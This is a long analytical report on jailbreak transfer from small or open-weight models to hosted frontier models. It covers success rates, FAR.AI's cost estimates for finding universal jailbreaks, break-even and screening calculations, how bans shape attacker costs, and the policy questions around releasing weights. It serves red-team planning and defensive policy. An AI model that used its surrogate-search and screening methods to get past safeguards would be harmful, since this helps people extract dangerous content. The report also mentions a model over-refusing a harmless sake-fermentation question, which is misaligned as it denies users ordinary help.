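Developers often sell a small and a large version of the same model, and a tester might hope to develop attacks on the cheaper one that also work on the other. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests this with attacks on an agent's memory, in which hostile text stored in one session takes effect in a later one. The researchers tuned prompts against GPT-5-mini and reused them unchanged on GPT-5, both from August 2025.

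The attack's success rate depended on how the agent stored its memories. When the agent retrieved stored passages that seemed relevant, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5. When past sessions stayed in the prompt, the rate fell from 60% on GPT-5-mini to 35% on GPT-5. It fell from 85% to 0% with a memory system called Mem0, and from 15% to 5% in a fourth setting.

These totals imply that, with retrieved passages, between 63% and 88% of the cases that worked on GPT-5-mini also worked on GPT-5, while with Mem0 none did. The paper suggests that Mem0 accepts hostile text only in a precise format, so a prompt must suit the specific model that handles it.

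GPT-5 may not be safer than GPT-5-mini in the settings where jailbreaks transferred poorly. The researchers expect that a new search on GPT-5 would succeed more often, but found it too expensive to run. Both models are hosted, so the test shows how well a smaller related model can stand in for a larger one but doesn't show whether a local copy can.

### Newer targets and a claim of direct transfer

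In September 2026, the security news site CyberScoop published an interview that describes jailbreaks found on small open models as transferring straight to frontier systems. The experiments support this for some prompts and some systems. Prompts from a 14-billion-weight Qwen got harmful answers from every hosted model that Wu and colleagues tried, but they averaged 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. To judge such a claim, readers need to know which systems the speaker means, how many prompts failed, and whether those systems would have answered the same requests without a jailbreak.

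The age of the models tested also limits all the published figures. *JailBound* appeared in November 2026, but the newest hosted models in its results were already a year old. The newest models in the replay tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were available by May 2026. Neither study measures transfer to models released since the middle of that year. The older results show no steady trend from which to estimate it, because Gemini 3 Pro was easier to jailbreak than Gemini 2.5 Pro in *JailBound* but much harder in the prompt-injection replay (16% against 45%).

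Researchers also have a reason to avoid the most resistant targets. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks almost never succeeded on the most advanced hosted models. That left too little to measure in a study of defences, so they chose older and smaller models. If others do the same, published success rates will tend to come from models on which attacks still work.

Even a current figure may not apply to every user. Luo and Han point out that a provider can apply stricter filters to an account that has repeatedly broken its rules. The same prompt could then work for a new customer but fail for a researcher who has spent a week sending the model harmful requests.

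## What local testing costs and what it saves

A local search for jailbreaks can save at most what a direct search on the hosted model would have cost, and that cost varies enormously between models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated this cost for four hosted models in July 2026. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety group in Berkeley.

The attacks combined techniques from a set of 67 known ones, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) chose another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

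| Hosted model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding just one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | over $14,200 |

(The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on either model.)

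*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch post, summarises the average costs by saying that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300". It also says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain tested. The technical report supports only the first claim, because it counts any attack that works in at least one domain.

### How FAR.AI counted the cost

The average cost is the total API fees (the provider's charges for each request) divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying the average by that number gives total fees of about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The first round of testing alone sent each model 40,000 requests, so the average request cost at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini. These figures exclude wages and the cost of building the toolkit.

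An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of stopping at the first success. They multiplied the price of a request by the number of attacks tried and the number of requests per attack. They also corrected for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten variants of the same idea by chance than one of ten unrelated ideas.

The attacker in this estimate tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Attacks that pass this screen are tried on another 95 requests, which completes the full test of 103. Suppose a request costs 10 cents, 5% of attacks pass the screen and one attack in 50 is universal. An attack then needs 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 requests on average, and finding a universal one costs about $64. Giving every attack the full test would cost $515. In FAR.AI's own estimates for Grok and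 Gemini, screening cut the cost by a factor of 5 to 11.

Local testing should be compared with this screening, which runs on the hosted model itself, so its results don't have to transfer from another model. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass the eight-request screen 97% of the time.

### What "held" means

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted as universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They consider these attacks more effective against well-protected models but too expensive to run at this scale.

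The automated judges missed 23.6% of the answers that human readers counted as jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judges to score it at 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed successes are less of a concern for the two models that resisted the attacks, because human readers checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models by the same developers, and after a second look counted none as a jailbreak.

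The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If more than about 3 in 1,000 random attacks were universal, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one more than 95% of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. The conversion to dollars is less reliable, because the report gives the same $14,200 for all four models in biology, whether or not attackers screen, although its formula depends on both the model's prices and the screening. The difference between 63 successes and none is much better established than the "hundredfold" difference in cost.

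In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's best-protected systems. He said FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI, Google and Grok's developer have all released newer models since July, and such results can date quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. In a later version of its ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third. The $58 figure may therefore no longer apply, but F5's tests differ from FAR.AI's, so its ranking does not show what Grok 4.7 would cost to break.

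The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The November figures for requests about chemical and biological weapons are 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates measure single successes, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, but they show that a well-protected model can still occasionally fail.

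A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system classified the question as biology and passed it to an older model. FAR.AI's figures do not account for such mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures how reliably models answer harmless requests.

### A break-even rule

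Whether a local search is worth the trouble depends on five quantities:

- F, the cost of setting up the local model and the search
- s, the cost of finding one prompt that works locally
- h, the cost of testing one prompt on the hosted model, including the risk of a ban
- t, the transfer rate
- n, the number of hosted tests that a direct search would need

Each local success costs s to find and h to try on the hosted model, and on average it takes 1/t of them to get one that works there. Local work pays if

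F + (s + h)/t < n × h.

Solving for the transfer rate gives t > (s + h)/(nh − F), provided nh > F. If F = 20, s = 5, h = 1 and n = 100, local work is worthwhile when t is above 6/80, or 7.5%. These numbers are invented, and a tester would have to replace them with real ones.

The number of direct tests, n, matters a lot. The table keeps the other invented numbers but derives n from FAR.AI's success rates, counting each attack as one prompt.

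| Direct search | n | Transfer rate at which local work pays |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, expert-chosen attacks | 1.3 | Never |
| Grok 4.5, random attacks | 16 | Never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, random attacks | 56 | Above 17% |
| A model that held, random attacks | More than 330 | Above 2% or less |

Searching for jailbreaks directly on Grok costs less than setting up a local search, so local testing would save nothing even if every jailbreak transferred. The same would be true of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest model to jailbreak in a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time on Nemotron and 0.3% of the time on the hardest model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

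Local work could therefore save the most on well-protected models, but jailbreaks also transferred worst to those models in the replay tests described earlier. Gleave also says that attacks developed using an open model's internals now transfer less well to closed models, because companies' training methods have diverged. The low threshold in the last row doesn't help if the transfer rate is close to zero.

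The rule also assumes that prompts succeed or fail independently, but prompts from one search tend to fail together. With a transfer rate of 30%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent prompts works on the hosted model. If the ten are variants of one idea that either transfers or doesn't, the chance stays at 30%. A tester whose first few prompts all fail should usually start a different search instead of trying more prompts from the same one.

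### Wages, bans and prize money

Wages can exceed the API fees. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the cost rose from $17 to $700. Each week of the expert work that Gleave mentions would cost $4,000. Preparing a local copy would cost $800 before the search begins if it takes a tester one working day. By comparison, in the domains where FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks, an attacker who screens would pay an estimated $581 at most in API fees to find one directly.

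In the tests, open-weight models were also 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. This keeps s low, but a prompt that jailbreaks an easy model often fails on a harder one, so t tends to be low when s is low.

The risk of a ban adds to h. If a request costs 10 cents and carries a 1% chance of losing an account that costs $20 to replace, h is 30 cents instead of 10. Gleave considers bans a weak defence at present because new accounts are cheap. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without asking users to prove their identity.

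Making hosted tests more expensive also makes local tests more attractive. If h rises from 1 to 2 in the first example, the break-even transfer rate falls from 7.5% to 3.9%. A provider that relies on bans may therefore push some attackers to test on local copies, where it can't observe them. An authorised red team doesn't have this reason to work locally, because the provider can exempt its accounts from bans.

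Prize contests are another way to pay for direct tests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaks of leading companies' models. Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million in all, and its contests have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. That is roughly 12 cents in prizes per conversation, not counting the cost of running the models and judging the results. In one set of results, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. The organisers pay for successes, so participants are mostly unpaid for failed attempts.

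AI systems can now do part of this work. FAR.AI's toolkit assembled and ran several hundred thousand prompts automatically. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions AI attackers trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them when an attack succeeds. This training takes many attempts, which are cheap to run against a local model.

However, automation does not always favour local work. If it cuts s from 5 to 1 in the first example, the break-even transfer rate falls to 2.5%. But if it also cuts the number of direct tests needed from 100 to 30, the rate rises to 20%, because attacking the hosted model has become easier too.

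### Screening 1,000 prompts on a local copy

A red team usually wants to find as many weaknesses as it can, not just the first. Suppose it tries 1,000 prompts on a local copy and 100 work, 30 of which also work on the hosted model. Of the 900 that fail locally, another 18 (2%) work on the hosted model.

| | Hosted tests | Successes found | Successes per 100 hosted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything on the hosted model | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8 |
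| Test only the local successes | 100 | 30 | 30 |

Screening finds 30 of the 48 working prompts, or 62.5%, with a tenth of the hosted tests. Only 2% of the prompts that fail locally work on the hosted model, but there are nine times as many local failures as successes, so they account for the other 18 working prompts, more than a third of the total.

Whether to test the other 900 prompts depends on the price per test. At $1 a test, the 18 missed prompts would cost $50 each to find. At 10 cents, close to the most FAR.AI can have paid on average for Grok or Gemini, they would cost $5 each. Skipping all 900 would then save $90, less than an hour's pay at the wage assumed above. A team worried about missing a serious weakness should test them.

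Screening makes more sense when each hosted test is slow or expensive, for example because an expert has to read the answer or the model works on a task for an hour. Screening also makes more sense when the provider limits the number of tests.

### Ranking prompts and checking for regressions

In the example, a prompt that works locally is 15 times as likely to work on the hosted model as one that fails locally. A team with only 100 hosted tests would find about 5 working prompts if it chose at random and 30 if it started with the local successes. Local results are useful for deciding what to try first, but they are a poor reason for discarding a prompt.

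Rankings of techniques may carry over less well. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others raised them in some cases and lowered them in others. A technique might rank first on one local model because of a quirk of that model, so a ranking based on several local models should be more reliable.

A local copy also can't show how serious a jailbreak is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a severity scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The first depends on the information the hosted model can provide, since a small local model may answer a dangerous question with nonsense where a frontier model would give real help.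 Developers also disagree about severity. Gleave says one company treated a type of universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap.

Regression checks are a better use of local tests. A developer keeps a collection of old jailbreaks and runs them on every new version of its model to see whether a weakness has returned or was never fixed. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) shows why this is worth doing, since a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changes. Cisco recommends publishing success rates for each type of attack with every release and blocking a release if the most important rates get worse.

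Someone outside the company can do the same with open-weight models. A local file also stays the same, while a provider can change a hosted model's filters without notice. But both versions have to run in the same format, since two 4-bit copies can refuse at quite different rates. Each prompt also needs several runs because some answers change by chance. Suppose 20 of 400 stored prompts worked on the old version and 40 work on the new one. If the prompts are independent, that rise is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. If most of the 20 new successes are variants of one prompt, the developer may have only one new weakness to fix.

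### Local tests cannot certify a hosted model

If all 1,000 prompts had failed on the local copy, 20 of them could still have worked on the hosted model, at the 2% rate used above. More local tests would not reveal this, because the error comes from the difference between the two models, not the sample size.

The team can measure the gap only by sending the hosted model some of the prompts that failed locally. If it tests a random 100 of the 900 and none works, the true success rate across all 900 is probably below 3%, by the same rule of thumb that FAR.AI used. Up to 27 prompts could still work. Testing 300 without a success would lower that limit to about 9.

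The hosted system also includes defences that the local copy lacks. Timm and colleagues recommend separate checks on the prompt, the answer, the model's reasoning and its internal activations, so that one check can catch what another misses. If a provider uses these, many jailbreaks that work locally will fail on the hosted system, and testers cannot tell which ones from local tests alone. Even a test on the hosted system covers only the attacks tried and the version running that week. FAR.AI therefore describes its leaderboard as a minimum standard and does not certify that the models that withstood its attacks are secure.

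## Whether releasing weights endangers a developer's hosted models

A developer that publishes weights may make it easier for attackers to prepare attacks on its own hosted product. The risk depends largely on how closely the published model matches the hosted one.

| Arrangement | Examples | What a local copy shares with the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Thinking Machines' Inkling | Everything except precision, hidden prompts, filters and monitoring |
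| Smaller relative | OpenAI's gpt-oss beside GPT-5, Google's Gemma beside Gemini | Some training data, methods or tools |
| Unrelated model | Alibaba's Qwen used against Anthropic's Claude | Only what models from different developers have in common |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 over the internet before publishing its weights. In the US, Thinking Machines published the full weights of Inkling and also offers the model on its own customisation service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A jailbreak found on an unmodified download of such a model should work on the hosted version about as reliably as it would if repeated on the download, unless a filter or hidden prompt stops it. A jailbreak found on a 4-bit copy would also be subject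 to the losses that Kaya measured.

An open-weight model that is related to a hosted model overlaps with it only partly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training gpt-oss with techniques similar to those used for o3, one of the company's hosted reasoning models. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, and OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove dangerous material about weapons from the training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI study of how attackers could misuse gpt-oss, reports that the safety training used the company's latest methods and datasets. Because OpenAI did this training with most of the weights already at about 4 bits, a home user can run gpt-oss without rounding it further.

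Gemma may be even closer to its hosted counterpart, Gemini. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) states that Gemma 3 was pretrained by distillation from a more capable teacher model. If that teacher was a Gemini model, Google itself trained Gemma 3 to imitate Gemini. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini.

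Across four sets of jailbreak prompts, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 97.9% to 99.3% of the time, and OpenAI's hosted o4-mini 97.4% to 99.1%. These similar scores don't show whether jailbreaks transfer, because the two models could have failed on the same prompts or on entirely different ones. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few days after gpt-oss-120b.

### Marginal risk

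The marginal risk of releasing weights is the risk added beyond what attackers could already do. In a 2024 report on open weights, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from weights that were already public.

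The risk that a release adds through transferred jailbreaks depends on how much better a surrogate it is than the best one attackers already have. Suppose 20% of the prompts found on existing open models work on a hosted model, and 35% of those found on a planned release would. The release then raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. If finding a prompt locally costs $5 and testing it on the hosted model costs $1, as in the earlier example, the average cost of a working jailbreak falls from $30 to about $17.

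The baseline can change quickly. When OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss would advance the biological capabilities of open models, it first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the evaluation, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, partly because of how capable those two models were.

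A developer can misuse this reasoning. NTIA warned that distributing another unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that small increases can compound over successive releases. For example, if five releases each raised the transfer rate by 3 percentage points, the rate would go from 20% to 35%, although each release would look only slightly worse than the one before.

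### Gemma 3 as a stand-in for Gemini

The main concern is that a close relative of a hosted model should be a better surrogate for it than an unrelated model. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that accept images as well as text. It studied an attacker who sends a harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to comply.

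They trained image generators to produce adversarial images for four open models, then tried the images on four hosted ones. In one version they trained the generators separately, and in the other they trained them together so that each specialised in its own model's weaknesses. The table gives success rates in per cent on requests from AdvBench.

| Hosted target | Open surrogate | Trained separately | Trained together |
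|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2-VL-7B | 43.6 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | GLM-4V-9B | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | MiniGPT-4 13B | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| At least one of the four | – | 69.5 | 86.8 |

Xiang and colleagues report that these pairings worked better than random ones, which supports the idea that related models make better surrogates. They give no figures for the random pairings, so we don't know how large the advantage is. The only pair from different developers, MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4o, did better than the Gemma and Qwen pairs, possibly because GPT-4o was easier to attack. MiniGPT-4 is also indirectly related to OpenAI's models, since it builds on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

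The study also did not measure how often the hosted models comply with plain requests. Separately trained generators succeeded on 38.5% of requests to Qwen2-VL-7B, the model they were trained to attack, but on 43.6% of requests to Qwen-VL-Max. An attack should normally work less well on a model it was not trained to attack, so Qwen-VL-Max may refuse less in general. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also about a year older than Gemma 3, and a Gemini model of the same generation might have been a closer match.

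Other results in the study suggest more clearly that related models share weaknesses. Xiang and colleagues ran GCG separately on four text models from different families, and 75% of requests got at least one model to comply, compared with 82% expected if the models' failures were independent. For four Llama models, the figures were 39% and 57%, so the Llama models tended to comply with the same requests. But each model received its own prompts, so these results don't test whether a prompt that works on one model also works on another.

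Evidence on gpt-oss points the other way. As described earlier, jailbreak conversations found on gpt-oss-120b worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5, so gpt-oss-120b's relation to GPT-5 gave them no visible advantage.

A second concern is that a release is irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, although the developer can still change the hosted model. Each time the developer retrains or replaces it, the old public model becomes a poorer surrogate, though perhaps only slightly. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, about half of the tuned prompts that worked on a public model still worked after a round of fine-tuning. A company that keeps serving exactly the weights it published doesn't get this limited protection.

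### Whether attackers need the release

Releasing a model's weights may add little risk because attackers can already use other open models as surrogates. Prompts from an unrelated Qwen model had some success on every hosted system that Wu and colleagues tried. This argument is weakest for the best-protected models. In the prompt-injection competition, none of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. When attacks from existing surrogates almost never work on a hosted model, access to the weights of a close relative could help attackers a lot.

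Attackers can also distil their own surrogate from a hosted model's harmless answers. Angell and colleagues did this with open models standing in for the hosted one. It takes tens of thousands of requests and a training run, and the provider may notice. Releasing the weights of a related model saves attackers this work.

The strongest reply to this concern is that someone with capable weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can train the model to stop refusing. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. To estimate the worst an attacker could do, OpenAI itself removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. When the public and hosted weights are the same, an attacker who can run the model gains little harmful information by jailbreaking the hosted version.

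The largest open models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from altered frontier models. Someone with only a laptop might still prefer to jailbreak the hosted version, with prompts that a better-equipped person found using the open weights.

Attacks on other people's systems are a more important exception. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a hosted model whose weights are public. An attacker who wants the company's emails has to fool that assistant. Removing refusals from a private copy doesn't help, but practising prompt injections on identical weights might. NTIA listed prompt injection among the ways people could use open models to attack other AI systems.

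When the open model is a smaller relative of the hosted one, how useful a transferred jailbreak is depends on what the hosted model can do that the open one can't. This gap can be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On cyber tasks, the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). As the gap narrows, attackers have less reason to jailbreak the hosted model, but the open model itself becomes more dangerous.

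### Testing transfer before publication

Until the weights are published, only the developer can test whether jailbreaks found on them transfer to its hosted model. It could search for jailbreaks on the planned release and, with the same effort, on the best existing open models. It would then try both sets on the hosted product with its filters on, and send the same requests without jailbreaks as a baseline. The difference between the two transfer rates is the marginal risk that the release poses to the hosted product.

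To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 35% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 135 independent prompts from each source. The developer should also test compressed copies of the release, because many attackers would use them. Any prompts that transfer could go into the hosted model's safety training before the weights are released.

OpenAI's published tests of gpt-oss covered the default model and whether attackers could fine-tune it to a dangerous level of capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also investigated whether the release would advance open models' biological capabilities. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the fine-tuning tests, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers run similar checks before release by tampering with their own models and comparing them with existing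 ones. Neither OpenAI's tests nor these checks include trying the open model's jailbreaks on a hosted model.

### Training the two models differently

A developer could also make the open model less like the hosted one. NTIA suggested training a model on "distinct objective functions" before release and weakening its ability to produce dangerous information, but cautioned that little was known about how well different safeguards work.

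Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In Chang and colleagues' study, fewer reliable jailbreaks transferred between models from separate pretraining runs than between models from the same run. Tan and colleagues' PGP-Guard reduced transfer much more, but only in tests against their own attack.

Pretraining an open model separately from the hosted one is expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Giving the two models different safety training would be cheaper, but if the developer keeps its best methods for the hosted model, users of the open one are less protected. OpenAI used its latest safety methods on gpt-oss, which protects those users better but may also make gpt-oss a better surrogate for developing attacks on OpenAI's hosted models.

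Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable protections for open weights, because users can't reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. But an attacker can still use such a model as a surrogate for a hosted one. The attacker only needs to see whether a prompt stops the open model from refusing, and can then use that prompt to get the dangerous information from the hosted model.

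### Filters and delayed releases

Filters around a hosted model still protect it when its weights are public, and the provider can update the filters after the release. Xiang and colleagues tested two published defences that leave the weights unchanged. Their strongest attack on a group of four undefended open text models got a harmful answer from at least one model for every request. The success rate fell to 77% with one defence and 73% with the other. These defences were research methods rather than commercial filters, and the attack needed only one of the four models to give a harmful answer. A single well-protected product could resist attacks much better, as FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

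Tse and colleagues recommend publishing safety classifiers with open models because the classifiers prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled attackers, although anyone with the weights can switch them off. But if the developer uses the same classifier on its hosted product, publishing it removes the protection of secrecy and lets attackers practise against the filter as well as the model.

Delaying the release of weights gives a developer time to test the model and strengthen its hosted product. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends staged releases and support for defenders, and the company held back the weights of its smaller model, Inkling-Small, until after testing. If a developer with a closed product waited until it had replaced its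 hosted model, the related open model would also be a less accurate surrogate for the new hosted one. No experiment has measured how quickly jailbreak transfer declines across generations of one company's models.

Releasing a model in stages does not settle whether the final release is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Anthropic's objection concerned misuse of GLM-5.3 itself, not attacks on Z.AI's hosted version. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the debate, as do the companies that promote open ones.

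A developer can also give the weights only to approved researchers. This limits the number of possible attackers but excludes researchers whom the developer doesn't know or doesn't like. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for openness where developers can manage the risks responsibly.

### Benefits for defenders and researchers

Much of what researchers know about transfer comes from open weights, including the work on refusal directions and on similarity between models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open weights in some of its research on model transparency. It also points out that providers can't change or withdraw them, so researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same model.

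Jailbreak transfer can help defenders. If a related model with released weights makes it easier for attackers to find weaknesses in a hosted model, it also helps outside researchers find and report weaknesses that the developer's staff missed. Whether this makes the hosted model safer overall depends on who finds the weaknesses first and how quickly the developer fixes them.

Open models also help defenders protect other systems. NTIA noted that companies can adapt them to a particular network and use them to detect cyberattacks without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. It added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, so less of the benefit depends on open weights.

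gpt-oss offers two concrete examples. OpenAI did not train the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, so that outsiders could study whether reading this reasoning reveals misbehaviour. On a set of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b also scored nearly as well as o3. That could matter to clinics that can't afford a hosted model or can't send patient records to one.

Tse and colleagues list wider benefits of open weights, including better support for languages that large companies neglect and less dependence on a few firms. They caution that outside scrutiny improves safety only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says that open weights have clear benefits and that it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed models. A developer that withholds a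 model because jailbreaks might transfer to its hosted models would therefore give up well-established benefits to avoid a risk that nobody has measured properly.

### Official guidance

NTIA warned in its 2024 report that experiments on open weights could reveal new ways to exploit proprietary models, because open models are easier to manipulate and "can share properties with closed models". According to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the agency still recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions. It left room for limits on future releases if evidence justified them. The report is now mainly of historical interest, since President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

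The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, including open ones. Tse and colleagues summarise the duties as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. A company could do all of this separately for its open and hosted models without trying one model's jailbreaks on the other.

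One of the code's exemptions doesn't account well for the risk that jailbreaks transfer. A company can skip independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison uses benchmark scores and features such as architecture, and companies usually have enough information to make it only with their own models or open ones. A small open relative of a hosted model could be a natural candidate for this exemption, but the same resemblance could make it a better surrogate for finding jailbreaks that work on the hosted model.

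The main documents of 2026 focus on misuse of the open model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends that developers test what attackers could do after removing a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues propose suspending a release that crosses a red line for dangerous capabilities and restricting or staging one that poses a tolerable risk. This focus makes sense for the most capable open models, because attackers can misuse them without using a hosted product. It makes less sense when a developer publishes a small, fairly harmless model related to a much more capable hosted one. Such a release could pass every capability test and still help attackers jailbreak the hosted model.
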